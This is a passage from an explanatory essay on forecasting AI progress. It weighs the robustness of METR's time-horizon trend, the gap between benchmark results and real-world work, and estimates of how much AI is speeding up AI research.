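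The best models passed through much of the flat region during 2023 and 2024, which may have made trends measured from those years look too steep. But this can't explain the whole speed-up, because between February and November 2025 the longest time horizon in version 1.1 rose from 60 to 320 minutes, well above the flat region, with a doubling time of less than four months. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that the growth is exponential.

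The times people take to complete the tasks are also uncertain, and 29% of the tasks lack usable measurements. ErnestScribbler's *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026) allowed for this uncertainty and for people's failed attempts. It found that the time horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. A factor of 2.3 is about 1.2 doublings, which would shift a forecast by about five months if the time horizon doubles every four months. Forecasts of distant dates depend much more on the doubling time than on the exact time horizon today. However, the doubling time itself could be wrong if METR used more skilled people for the harder tasks, which remains untested.

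A more serious doubt is whether the trend applies to ordinary work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared data on AI use inside OpenAI and Google with estimates of METR's measure for the same models. At 80% success, the estimates were 33 times as long as the tasks AI could do at OpenAI and 41 times as long as those at Google. If the gap stayed at 33 times, AI's time horizon on real work would lag METR's measure by five doublings, or 20 months if each doubling takes four months. Naam finds that the gap is growing, which would mean that the time horizon on real work doubles more slowly and the lag will keep increasing.

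Naam estimated the METR values for these models from another index, and critics have pointed out that some of the companies' tasks may have been impossible for anyone. Still, METR's own results support the general concern. Its earlier work found that AI does worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judge the whole result instead of running an automatic test. In the November assessment, METR staff judged none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). AI was also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A forecaster can extrapolate the coding trend correctly and still be years too early in predicting when AI will replace researchers.

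### When AI speeds up its own development

The strongest reason to expect AI progress to outpace a straight-line extrapolation is that AI now does much of the work of improving AI. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) uses METR's finding that the rate of progress has doubled to infer how much faster researchers must be working.

AI progress comes from more computing power for training and from better methods. If each normally contributes half and computing power keeps growing at its old pace, methods must improve three times as fast to double the overall pace of progress. Finding new methods takes labour and experiments, and experiments also need computing power. If labour and experiments matter equally, tripling the pace of new methods without more experiments takes nine times as much labour. Cotra gives a range of four to nine times and raises her rough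 estimate to ten because each new improvement is harder to find than the last. Anthropic's staff informally report a 12-fold speed-up.

If better AI keeps raising this figure, progress will keep accelerating. In the formula for blending rates, *w* should then be greater than 1, because future progress will be faster than even the recent rate. Cotra calculates that a simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

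The calculation is very sensitive to the speed-up it starts from. If methods contribute half of progress and no allowance is made for harder problems, the low end of METR's range, a speed-up of 1.3 times, implies about 2.6 times as much labour, while the high end, 3 times, implies 25 times as much. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, and that much of it had several plausible interpretations. Outsiders therefore can't check whether AI caused most of the speed-up.

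In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) expects AI to automate AI research much sooner than he previously thought, because AI is both better at research and improving faster than he had realised. He is less sure that progress will then keep accelerating. That would require more capable AI to provide more research labour, that labour to produce more progress, and that progress to be large enough to start the next round.

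The recent speed-up rules out the view that a shortage of computing power for experiments would prevent any acceleration, but the shortage could still limit progress later. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that METR has so far seen no clear bottleneck or strong diminishing returns. If either appears once progress reaches three or four times the old pace, forecasts that extend the acceleration of 2026 will predict advances too early, even if METR measured that acceleration correctly.
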